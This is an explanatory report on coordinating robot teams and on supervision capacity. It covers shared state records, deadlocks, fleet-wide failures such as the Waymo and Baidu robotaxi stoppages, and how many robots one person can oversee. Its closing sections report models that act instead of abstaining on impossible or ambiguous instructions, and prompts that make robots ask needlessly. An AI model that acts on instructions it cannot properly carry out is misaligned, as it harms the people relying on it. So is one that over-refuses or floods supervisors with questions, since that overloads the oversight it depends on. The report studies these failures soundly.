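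A report can also fail to name any object. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) tested four small open models on 350 synthetic scenarios. Each model had to combine reports from robots and sensors and judge whether a particular object was in a normal state. The two weakest models failed to name the right object 21% and 31% of the time, nearly always because they named none. A shared record can automatically reject entries that name no object, but the robots then have to do without the information. Larger models may make this error less often.

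### Conflicting writes and late reports

Suppose the arm and the mobile robot both read version 7 of the entry for tray 14. The arm records that it has packed a bearing in slot 3 and saves the entry. The mobile robot then saves its own copy with a new tray position. That copy still lists slot 3 as empty, so saving it erases the arm's update, and the arm may try to pack a second bearing there.

A version number prevents this. The database accepts a change only if the robot's copy has the current number, and then raises the number by one. The arm's change creates version 8, so the database rejects the mobile robot's change, which was based on version 7. The mobile robot has to read the entry again and reapply its change. Keeping the write with the latest timestamp is less reliable, because a robot whose clock runs two seconds fast can overwrite a newer observation.

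Late reports need different treatment. A camera message that slot 3 is full might arrive after the mobile robot has replaced tray 14 with tray 15. In Bezerra and Yamazaki's scenarios, each report is labeled with a "state epoch", a number that changes when the underlying situation does. A late report counts only if it is about the current epoch. In the packing cell, the epoch could change whenever a new tray arrives.

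Conflicting reports can temporarily mislead a model even if its final answer is right. In three of four input formats, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell to 20–25% after the third report, which often introduced conflicting or weak counterevidence, then recovered to 62–81% after the fourth. In the other format, accuracy never fell below 64%. A test that scores only the final answer would miss these errors, but a robot that moved after the third report would have acted on them.

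### Words that depend on the robot

The same word in a shared description can have different meanings for different robots. When a mobile robot faces a robot arm across a bench, the mobile robot's left is the arm's right. "Within reach" depends on the length of the arm, and "clear" might mean that nothing blocks the wheels for one robot and that nothing blocks the gripper for the other.

RoboOS-NeXT reduces this problem by calculating relations such as "left", "in" and "near" from measured positions, in a frame of reference fixed to the table or shelf. For the packing cell, "reachable by the fixed arm" is a better entry than "reachable", and a weight in kilograms is better than "light".

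Verbs can be ambiguous too. He and colleagues found that "place" could mean either putting down an object the robot was already holding or picking one up first and then putting it down. The robot's agent normally resolves the ambiguity using a history of its recent actions. When the researchers removed the history, food preparation succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials, and they attributed seven of the nine failures directly to its absence. A shared record may therefore need to include what has already happened as well as what the receiving robot should do next.

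### A handoff that neither robot finishes

Suppose the mobile robot puts the bearing on a transfer stand and writes "delivered". The arm's program interprets "delivered" as "in the tray" and starts on the bolts. Both programs now treat the handoff as finished, so the bearing stays on the stand.

More messages can't remove every doubt, because on a network that can lose messages, the robot that sends the last confirmation can't be sure that it arrived. Evidence from the stand can settle where the bearing is. If a weight sensor shows that the bearing is still there, the handoff is incomplete, even if the robots have reported that it's complete.

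The record should also name exactly one owner at every moment. The mobile robot remains responsible for the bearing until the arm has gripped it and lifted it clear, and then a single write transfers ownership. When one gripper hands a part directly to another, the giving robot should keep its grip until the receiver's force sensor shows that the receiver is carrying the weight. Holding the part together for a moment does little harm if both robots grip it gently, but the part will fall if the giving robot lets go too early.

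Neither Hansen and Xu nor Tan and colleagues report how often handoffs succeed, so a buyer would have to measure it. A useful trial would count parts left without an owner and parts that two robots tried to take, separately from ordinary dropped parts.

### Robots that wait for each other

Suppose the arm finds a cracked bearing and puts it on the transfer stand for the mobile robot to remove. The stand and the mobile robot can each hold only one part, and the mobile robot arrives carrying a replacement. It can't unload because the stand is full, and it can't pick up the cracked bearing while it is carrying the replacement. The arm waits for the stand to be cleared, so neither machine will ever move, which engineers call a deadlock. No fault alarm goes off because both machines are working correctly.

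Tan and colleagues organise subtasks as a graph without loops, as do He and colleagues, so the plan itself can't require two steps to wait for each other. This deadlock can still happen unless the plan also requires robots to reserve the stand and the carrying space. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system mainly checks dependencies and can't yet reschedule work dynamically to reduce idle time.

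The simplest fix is to add a second place on the stand. Software can also require a robot to reserve everything it needs before it starts, or check for loops in the list of which robots are waiting for which others. A time limit catches deadlocks that nobody anticipated. When it expires, one chosen robot should back away, because if both back away and return together, they can repeat the conflict indefinitely.

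### One false "tray complete" entry

The following sequence starts with a single missed failure.

| Time | Event | What the systems list | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The bearing slips while the arm blocks the camera | Bearing packed, 90% confidence | Slot 3 is empty |
| 10:01 | The orchestrator closes the task | Tray 14 complete | The tray has five bolts and no bearing |
| 10:02 | The mobile robot reads the entry, collects the tray and writes "complete tray collected" | Two reports of a complete tray | Both rest on one observation |
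| 10:03 | The inventory system deducts the bearing | One bearing used | The bearing is on the bench |
| 10:06 | The arm finds the bearing and packs it in tray 15 | Tray 15 complete | The bearing meant for tray 15 is still on the stand |
| 10:08 | The mobile robot returns with another part | Stand occupied | The leftover bearing blocks the delivery |

The supervisor first notices a problem at 10:08, on a stand that seems unrelated to tray 14. By then the incomplete tray has left the cell.

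Most of the usual remedies wouldn't have helped. An expiry time wouldn't have removed the entry, because it was only a minute old. Version numbers wouldn't have rejected it, because no other robot had changed it. A rule that only a task's owner can update its entry wouldn't have blocked it either, because the arm owned the task. Provenance records could have helped by showing that the mobile robot was repeating the arm's report, if the software checked them before counting the repeat as a second confirmation.

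Checking the tray again would have worked best. Before the tray leaves the cell, the orchestrator should require a new picture with the arm out of the way and a weight reading, which would reveal the missing 200 grams. The check should happen then because reopening a task inside the cell takes a minute, while recalling a shipped tray may be impossible. The same rule should apply before other steps that the robots can't undo, such as sealing a box or scrapping a part.

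Once someone finds the error, they need to change "complete" to "incomplete" and also check the stock total and the entry for tray 15, which depend on the false report. Software can find the entries that need checking if each entry lists the ones it relied on. The record must also allow a status to move backwards. Xue and colleagues let a status move only forward, from unassigned to claimed, carried and then delivered, which stops late messages from reversing progress. Applied strictly, that rule would also prevent a false "delivered" from being corrected.

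### Task ownership that expires

If a robot claims a task and then breaks down, the task can stay claimed forever. Claims that expire avoid this. The arm might claim tray 14 for 60 seconds and renew the claim while it works. If the renewals stop, another robot can take over once the claim expires.

The first robot may have only lost its network connection and still be moving. It should therefore use its own clock to stop before its claim expires, and the team should confirm that the workspace is clear before another robot enters. Each new claim should also have a higher number than the last, so that the tray's controller can reject late commands from a previous owner.

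In *Systematic Multi-Agent Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), the software removes an unexplored place from the shared map as soon as a robot sets off for it. This prevents duplicate trips, but if the robot gets stuck on the way, the place may stay off the map until a robot reports it again. Marking the place as temporarily claimed would also prevent duplicate trips, and the place would become available again when the claim expired.

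### Why agreement is weak evidence

Adding sensors seems a natural way to guard against an entry that is recent but false. If three cameras each report an empty slot as full 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Now suppose all three cameras use the same perception model, and a reflection misleads all of them in 8% of cases. Their other errors are independent, and each camera is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 8.1% of the time, only slightly less often than a single camera. Robots with the same model can misjudge the same part or surface even if they stand in different places, so their errors are not independent.

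Counting two robots' reports as independent when one copied the other produces false confidence. If a slot is equally likely to be full or empty at first, and each report is right 90% of the time, one report of "full" makes it 90% likely that the slot is full. Two independent reports make it 98.8% likely. If the second robot copied the first, the correct figure is still 90%.

Bezerra and Yamazaki weight each report by the reliability of its source. A report with 90% confidence from a source with a reliability of 0.5 counts as only 70% accurate. In their tests, this kind of weighting identified the correct state 86% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple majority vote. The comparison favours weighting because the test also uses weighting to define the correct state.

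Storing the source of each report doesn't ensure that a language model uses it well. In the scenarios about source reliability, Qwen2.5-7B identified the correct state 20 percentage points less often when the input included the reports' sources and reliability. It did slightly better with them on another measure, which compares probabilities. Because the results are mixed, it would be safer for ordinary software to remove duplicates and weight the reports before a model reads them.

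### How many robots can outvote a faulty one

If a trusted central database counts the votes, three independent witnesses can outvote one that is wrong. This is harder when each robot keeps its own copy of the database, because a faulty robot can send different answers to different teammates. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

Suppose the arm, the mobile robot and an inspection camera must agree on whether a slot is full. The camera receives "slot empty" from the arm, but the mobile robot reports that the arm told it "slot full". The camera can't determine whether the arm sent conflicting messages or the mobile robot changed the message it received.

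Adding a fourth participant resolves this case. The arm sends its answer to the other three, and they tell one another what they received. Each then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If the arm is faulty, the other three still hold the same three versions and reach the same result. If one of those three is faulty, the two working ones each have at least two correct copies of the arm's answer.

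In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members with arbitrary faults, so four for one fault and seven for two. The result assumes that messages from working members arrive intact and within a known time, that receivers know who sent each message directly to them, and that members have no unforgeable way to sign messages. With unforgeable signatures and known delays, a smaller group can be enough. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision every time, even if the only possible fault is one member stopping.

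The voting rule guarantees that the robots agree, but they can still all be wrong. If four robots with the same perception model all mistake a reflection for a bearing, they can follow the rule perfectly and agree that the empty slot is full. A scale would therefore be a better purchase for the packing cell than two more robots with the same cameras.

Robot swarms instead use many robots that follow simple local rules. Yan and colleagues note that this redundancy can make a group robust when the task suits local interaction. A robot that stops completely may do little harm, because its neighbours can take over. A robot whose wheels fail but whose radio still works can do more harm, because it can keep renewing claims to tasks it will never reach. Robots should therefore have to show measured progress, such as a shorter distance to the shelf, before renewing a claim.

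## Why can many robots fail at once?

A robot can take over a broken neighbour's task only if it is still working, and sometimes one fault disables or misleads both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The arm and the mobile robot in the packing cell have different bodies and jobs, but they share an orchestrator, a network, a cloud service and a scene record, and one false entry in that record can mislead both. A company with 50 such cells would probably install the same software update in all of them.

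The shared cause can be a defect, or it can be an assumption that holds for a few robots but not for a large fleet, for example that they will rarely need help at the same time.

### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

At a site that runs around the clock, each mobile robot might be out of action 1% of the time. If the robots fail independently, two would both be out 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. Three would all be out for about 32 seconds a year.

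If a tenth of each robot's lost time comes from a cloud service that stops every robot when it fails, each robot is still out 1% of the time, so its records look the same as before. If the cloud service is down for a share *c* of the time, and each robot is out for its own reasons for a share *q* of the remaining time, all *n* robots are out together for *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ of the time. Here *c* is 0.1% and *q* is about 0.9%.

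| Robots | Time per year with all out, if independent | With the shared cloud fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 10 | Effectively none | 8.8 hours |

Adding spare robots beyond the second hardly reduces the time when every robot is down, but halving the cloud outages would reduce it by more than four hours a year.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, a tenth in this example, the beta factor. It's hard to measure because shared faults can be rare. If one occurs every two years on average, there's about a 61% chance that none will occur during a year-long trial.

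### A fleet of 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that practised packing phones into boxes. All of them used one action model, which ran on cloud servers that they reached through a single network link. The system trained the model on the robots' successful attempts and sent updated versions back to the fleet.

When one robot fails, the system restarts it without stopping the others. Each robot has a permanent place in the fleet, but its control program gets a new identity every time it starts. If a program stops responding, the system shuts it down without waiting to find out whether it has crashed or is only slow, because a slow program could resume later and send data alongside its replacement. The system then starts a new program for the same robot and rebuilds its connections. The robot begins a fresh attempt once a person has reset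 its workstation.

Meanwhile, the cloud may still be calculating a movement from the last picture the old program sent. The reply carries the old program's identity, so the new program discards it as out of date.

At 11:24, for example, robot 20 lost its connection to a motion sensor in its base. It took 11 minutes to restart and was back at work at 11:37. The other robots kept running in the meantime.

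The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to 30 incidents on 22 robots. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before. The researchers estimated from the day's records that a five-minute restart of the whole fleet after each fault would have preserved only 86% of the attempts.

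Some faults affected several robots. Memory exhaustion stopped robots 44 to 47 within two minutes of one another, and none returned before the run ended.

But the faults in the paper were local, so the 1.3% figure doesn't show how the fleet would handle a fault in the shared model or the loss of the network link. Without the link, none of the 96 robots would have received new movements to carry out. A bad model might be harder to notice, because the system checks for programs and connections that have stopped working. A model that directs a robot to put the charger in the wrong compartment still responds on time, and restarting the robot only reconnects it to the same model.

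The paper's tests show that training can make a shared model worse. In one test with 16 robots, the researchers removed the step that uses failures to choose training examples. The resulting model packed phones successfully in 64.2% of trials, down from 79.2% for the starting model. If a company sent such an update to a working fleet, failures would rise from about one attempt in five to more than one in three, even though every robot would be running normally.

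### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis provide the best public evidence of shared faults at scale, because hundreds of cars use the same software on public roads. Unlike cooperating robots, each taxi drives its own route and doesn't depend on another to finish a job, though a stopped taxi can block an ambulance. In the packing cell, by contrast, a stopped arm soon leaves the mobile robot with nowhere to deliver parts, so a fault in one machine can idle others that still work.

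On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

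The filing counts 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo doesn't report how long individual stops lasted. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

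City records show more of the effect on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move, but the city documented at least four such incidents. The city thinks its own count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

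The cars followed rules that did not work at that scale. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. To fix the problem, Waymo began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out.

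Some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A warehouse fleet could have the same problem in a narrow aisle.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* gives a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars and reports no injuries. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars, but 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400, so the fault may have stopped anything from a tenth to a quarter of the fleet.

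Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. One passenger told the outlet he was stuck on an overpass for nearly two hours before his car drove itself to the side of the road at about 10 pm. He left at about 11, after the police and a driver from the company arrived. The passengers' accounts in the article don't establish when the last car moved.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and two more specific explanations conflict. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so that they could collect data. The second explanation has somewhat better support because the report refers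 to an official inquiry, but it is still second-hand.

Service resumed in some outer districts in August. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause or the repair, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars lost contact with the cloud, they need a safer response than stopping in a traffic lane. If engineers sent a bad command, making the cars drive better without the cloud wouldn't help, because they had been ordered to stop. The company would instead need to limit how many cars one command can stop at once.

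### Staged updates and rollback

In a staged update, a company installs new software on a few robots first, and on the rest only if those few work well. The packing company might start with one cell, then move to five, then to all 50. Before each expansion, it would compare the updated cells with the others over the same days, so that a bad batch of parts isn't mistaken for a software fault.

The first stage has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. If an update causes an error in one step in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one such error. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 steps, and someone still has to notice the error.

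A staged release delays updates, including safety repairs, and requires supporting two versions at once. It also can't reveal a fault whose trigger never occurs during the trial. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked for years of ordinary driving, so they would probably have passed a staged release.

Software repairs need the same caution as other updates. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company issued a software update, but later paused service in Atlanta when another car drove into floodwater.

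Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. It works only if the old version is still available and can read the records the new one has written. With a cloud model, the supplier may control whether the old version stays available. Once Google had retired ER 1.6, for instance, a company that found a problem with ER 2 could not have gone back. Rollback also restores the old version's faults, including any security hole the update closed, and it doesn't repack trays that left the cell with parts missing. A company has to keep testing rollback as well as each new version, which adds to the cost of every update.

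Sometimes neither a repair nor an older version is ready, and the whole fleet has to stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California. After a second incident the next day, the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three cars making the same mistake suggests a shared software fault, though Kelety doesn't report one.

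### Working without the cloud

A robot that loses its connection should still be able to reach a safe state. The packing arm's safety functions must therefore run on the arm itself, and the arm should also have enough software on board to put down a part. The mobile robot needs a stored map and its own parking place, because the robots in the warehouse could block one another if they all went to the same place.

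Continuing to work is harder than stopping safely. An action model that runs on the robot could finish a tray from a saved plan, but the scene record would become outdated, and the arm would have no orchestrator to help with unexpected problems. A sensible limit would be to finish the current tray and then wait. Each robot would also need a more powerful computer, and a model small enough to run on it might perform worse than the cloud version.

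Reconnecting can cause a second failure if all the robots contact the cloud at once and overload it. Giving each robot a random delay of a few seconds spreads out the requests. The company should test all this by disconnecting the network during a trial, since an untested backup may not work.

According to 凤凰网, a draft national standard in China would require driverless cars to use their own systems to handle unstable communications or the loss of remote help.

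### Variety in sensors and models

Robots that run identical software have identical security weaknesses. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a compromise can spread from robot to robot, through shared memory or across a fleet. Separate access credentials for each robot and a way to disconnect one quickly can limit the spread.

Another precaution is to use different models, so that one fault doesn't affect every robot. If all 50 packing cells rely on a model that is unavailable 0.1% of the time, they all stop together for 8.8 hours a year. With 25 cells on each of two models that fail independently at that rate, all 50 would stop together for only about 32 seconds a year. But one half or the other would be stopped for about 17.5 hours a year, so the average loss per cell would be the same.

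Robots that depend on each other should share a model, while separate cells should use different ones. If the arm in each cell used one model and the mobile robot used the other, a fault in either model would stop every cell, and each cell would lose about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. Checks are an exception and should differ from what they check, as the scale that backs up the camera does.

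The company would have to test two models, train staff on both and keep two sets of procedures. The two models might also make some of the same errors, because models from different suppliers can learn them from similar training data. If both ran in the same data centre, a power cut there would still stop all 50 cells.

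## How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on what kind of help the robots need and how many need it at once. When a shared fault stops 50 packing cells, all 50 may need a person at about the same time.

### Driving, answering and watching

Driving a robot by remote control takes nearly all of a person's attention. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* compares it to driving a car. A car is almost always moving while the driver steers and can't be left alone for more than a moment, so one person can't drive two at once.

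Answering a robot's questions takes much less attention. The robot works on its own until it needs a decision, such as which of two bearings belongs in tray 14. One person can help many robots this way if the questions are short and infrequent.

Watching means looking for trouble that the robots haven't reported. A supervisor who divides their time equally among ten screens has about a one in ten chance of seeing a bearing fall if the fall is visible on one screen for a second.

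In practice, the same person often watches the robots, answers them, and drives one when it needs help. While the supervisor is driving a robot's arm to free a jammed bearing, nobody is watching or answering the other robots.

### The fan-out estimate

Human-robot interaction researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out". *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, estimates it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to attend to the robot. Adding the two and dividing by interaction effort gives the fan-out.

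If each robot works for 20 minutes before it needs an answer, and each answer takes 2 minutes, fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11 robots.

Olsen and Wood leave out the "plus one". They divide activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it and activity time includes that work. A robot that works through the 2-minute answer is active for 22 minutes, which gives 11 robots, while one that stands still is active for 20, which gives 10.

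Olsen and Wood began by measuring how long simulated robots could run without a person, but this overestimated how long users left them alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. How long a robot can run unattended in a laboratory is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many robots one person can supervise.

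### Why fan-out is an upper limit

The formula works only if each question arrives just as the supervisor finishes the last one. In practice, questions arrive irregularly, so robots sometimes have to wait for an answer, and at other times the supervisor has nothing to do.

In a simple queue model, *N* robots each ask a question every 20 minutes on average, and the supervisor takes an average of 2 minutes to answer. The supervisor is then busy for a share *b* = *N*/10 of the time. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary randomly, the average wait before an answer begins is 2*b*/(1 − *b*) minutes. That is 2 minutes with five robots and 8 minutes with eight. With ten, questions arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, so the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

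This calculation suits robots that set a problem aside and carry on with other work, because they can send new requests while they wait. A robot that stops until it gets an answer can't add another request to the queue, so waits are shorter, but it does no work while it waits.

| Robots | Average wait if robots carry on | Average wait if robots stop | Robots working at any moment, if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
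| 5 | 2 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 10 | No stable average | 3.5 minutes | 7.9 |
| 20 | No stable average | 18 minutes | 10.0 |

In the last row, a company has doubled its fleet from 10 robots to 20 but gets only about two more robots' worth of work. The number of robots working levels off at ten, which is the fan-out for robots that stop. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar plateau and point out that the task can also limit how many robots are useful. Three robots are no better than two if there are only two objects to find, and robots in a crowded space get in one another's way.

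*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time, so fan-out becomes neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. In the packing example, waiting time depends on the number of robots, and the two sides of the equation are equal at about 5.5 robots if the robots keep working while they wait. That is half the original estimate of 11. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

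They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor in this example would reach that level with seven robots.

### What happens when everyone asks at once

Suppose 50 robots ask 5 people for help at the same moment, so each person has 10 questions to answer. If each answer takes 2 minutes, the last robot in each line waits 18 minutes before a person starts on its question. An average taken over a quiet month would not show this delay.

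If all 50 robots send requests about the same fault, software can combine them, and one answer may be enough for all the robots. This doesn't work if 50 arms have stopped in different positions with different parts in their grippers.

On ordinary days, robots wait less when several supervisors share the questions. If five supervisors each look after their own eight robots, the average wait is 8 minutes. If all five answer whichever of the 40 robots has waited longest, the average falls to about 1.1 minutes, because no robot waits while a supervisor is free. But each supervisor then has to understand 40 robots instead of eight, which could make the answers slower.

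Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied groups of operators with an experiment and a simulation. The simulation suggested that even in a shared team, operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies rely mainly on remote staff to answer requests from the cars rather than to drive them. For example, Waymo's cars send staff requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals but still drive themselves.

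The number of cars per remote assistant is not very informative unless the company also discloses how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars and each answer takes a minute. To keep the assistant busy no more than 70% of the time, each car can request help only about once every 57 minutes. If a power cut makes each car request help every ten minutes, the service needs four assistants just to keep up, and about six to stay below 70%. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge during the San Francisco power cut.

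### Swarms

Fan-out also assumes that each robot needs separate attention. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a different approach in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more small aircraft and ground robots. A person gives the swarm a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software turns that tactic into movements for each robot.

A supervisor's workload depends on the number of separate decisions, not the number of robots. A hundred robots surrounding a building may need one decision, while ten robots packing different trays may need ten. The supervisor could easily tell all ten to "finish the current tray and wait", but that wouldn't help with a bearing stuck in one robot's packing cell.

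### Losing track of what the robots are doing

Besides waiting in a queue, a robot waits when the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Researchers call a person's grasp of events "situation awareness", which includes perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

Cummings and Mitchell simulated a military mission in which each operator supervised four highly automated aircraft. The operators changed routes when something unexpected happened and approved the use of weapons. When the researchers included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator in their capacity formula, the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise fell by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused more of this delay than queues did.

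More automation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the system acted unless the operator objected, there should have been little queuing, but predicted capacity was still 36% below the figure from the formula without waits because operators were slow to notice problems. For the 11 robots in the packing example, a 36% reduction would leave about seven, and a 67% reduction would leave between three and four. These figures are only a rough guide, since supervising a packing cell differs from supervising an air mission.

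People lose awareness when they have too much or too little to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can become bored and complacent during quiet periods, and that they can become biased towards accepting what an automated system proposes. A supervisor whose robots have worked well all week may approve the next request without looking at the picture.

Supervisors who distrust robots waste attention on them, as Olsen and Wood's early redirections show, while those who trust them too much let errors through. One way to detect over-trust is to occasionally send supervisors test requests with wrong suggested answers and count how many they approve. Spot checks of trays that nobody has questioned also help, but they need to be frequent. If one tray in 50 has an undetected fault, checking 20 trays has only about a one-in-three chance of finding any.

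### How a robot decides to ask

A supervisor can answer only the questions that robots ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a robot should ask.

The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, and the software reads the probability the model gives to each. Every option above a threshold goes on a shortlist. If the shortlist has only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the shortlist to a person.

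Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the model gives 90% to "pack the left bearing", the arm packs it. If it gives 55% to the left bearing and 35% to the right, the arm asks which one to pack.

Developers set the threshold using conformal prediction, the method described earlier for setting alarms. They collect example situations (400 in Ren and colleagues' experiments), mark the correct step in each, and choose a threshold so that the shortlist should include a correct step in, say, 85% of new situations. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

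In one test, a physical robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, but it had information about only some of those preferences. The target success rate was 75%.

| Method | Task success | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set, which uses uncalibrated probabilities | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

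KnowNo nearly doubled success compared with never asking, and it asked less often than the alternative. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that it needed 10% to 24% less help than other methods. But the robot still asked for help at more than half of its steps. If each step took a minute and each answer took two, one person could supervise only about two such robots. The test was deliberately full of ambiguous choices, so a packing arm with a clear parts list should ask much less often.

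A robot using a weaker model can still meet the target by asking for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the model Ren and colleagues mainly used.

The guarantee covers the choice of step, not the movement that follows. It also assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers correctly. Over-trust can undermine the last assumption. With an 85% target, the shortlist may lack a correct step in up to 15% of situations. If such a shortlist has several entries, a careful supervisor will reject them all, but a trusting one may pick the most plausible. If it has only one entry, the robot acts on it without asking.

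### Models that act when they should ask

More recent models don't ask reliably on their own. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain from instructions they can't properly carry out, whether by refusing, asking for clarification or otherwise holding back. The test has 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images of real scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the predecessor of ER 2, abstained on 16.5%.

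The results varied greatly with the type of problem. The examples here are adapted to the packing cell.

| Problem | Example | Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained | ER 1.6 abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Pack the gasket" when there is none | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Several possible objects | "Pack the bearing" when there are two kinds | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Personal preference | "Use my favourite tray" | 31.8% | 60.3% |
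| Too little information | "Put that over there" | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the tray in the bolt box" | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing ability | "Does the bearing smell burnt?" | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradiction | "Pack the bearing without touching it" | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| False assumption | "Close the drawer" when it is closed | 28.5% | 7.0% |

When several objects fitted the instruction, the models nearly always chose one. Doing so is a serious fault if the bearings are different sizes, but some of these choices may have been reasonable. Yeke and colleagues count "pick up the red bowl" as ambiguous when there are two red bowls, even though either bowl would often do. A packing arm that asked which of five identical bolts to use would score well on this part of the test but waste the supervisor's time.

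More reasoning didn't help overall. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no extra reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may help a model invent a workaround.

The standard prompt told the model to be "action-oriented" and say how it would complete the task, which probably encouraged it to act. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding examples and a rule about when to abstain raised ER 1.6's rate from 18.2% to 93.6%.

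That doesn't show that the model had learned when to ask. Every instruction in the test calls for abstaining, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. As with ASIMOV-Agentic, a fair score should also count needless questions, which can quickly overload a supervisor. In the earlier queue, if a cautious prompt made each robot ask every 10 minutes instead of every 20, just five robots would create a backlog that keeps growing.

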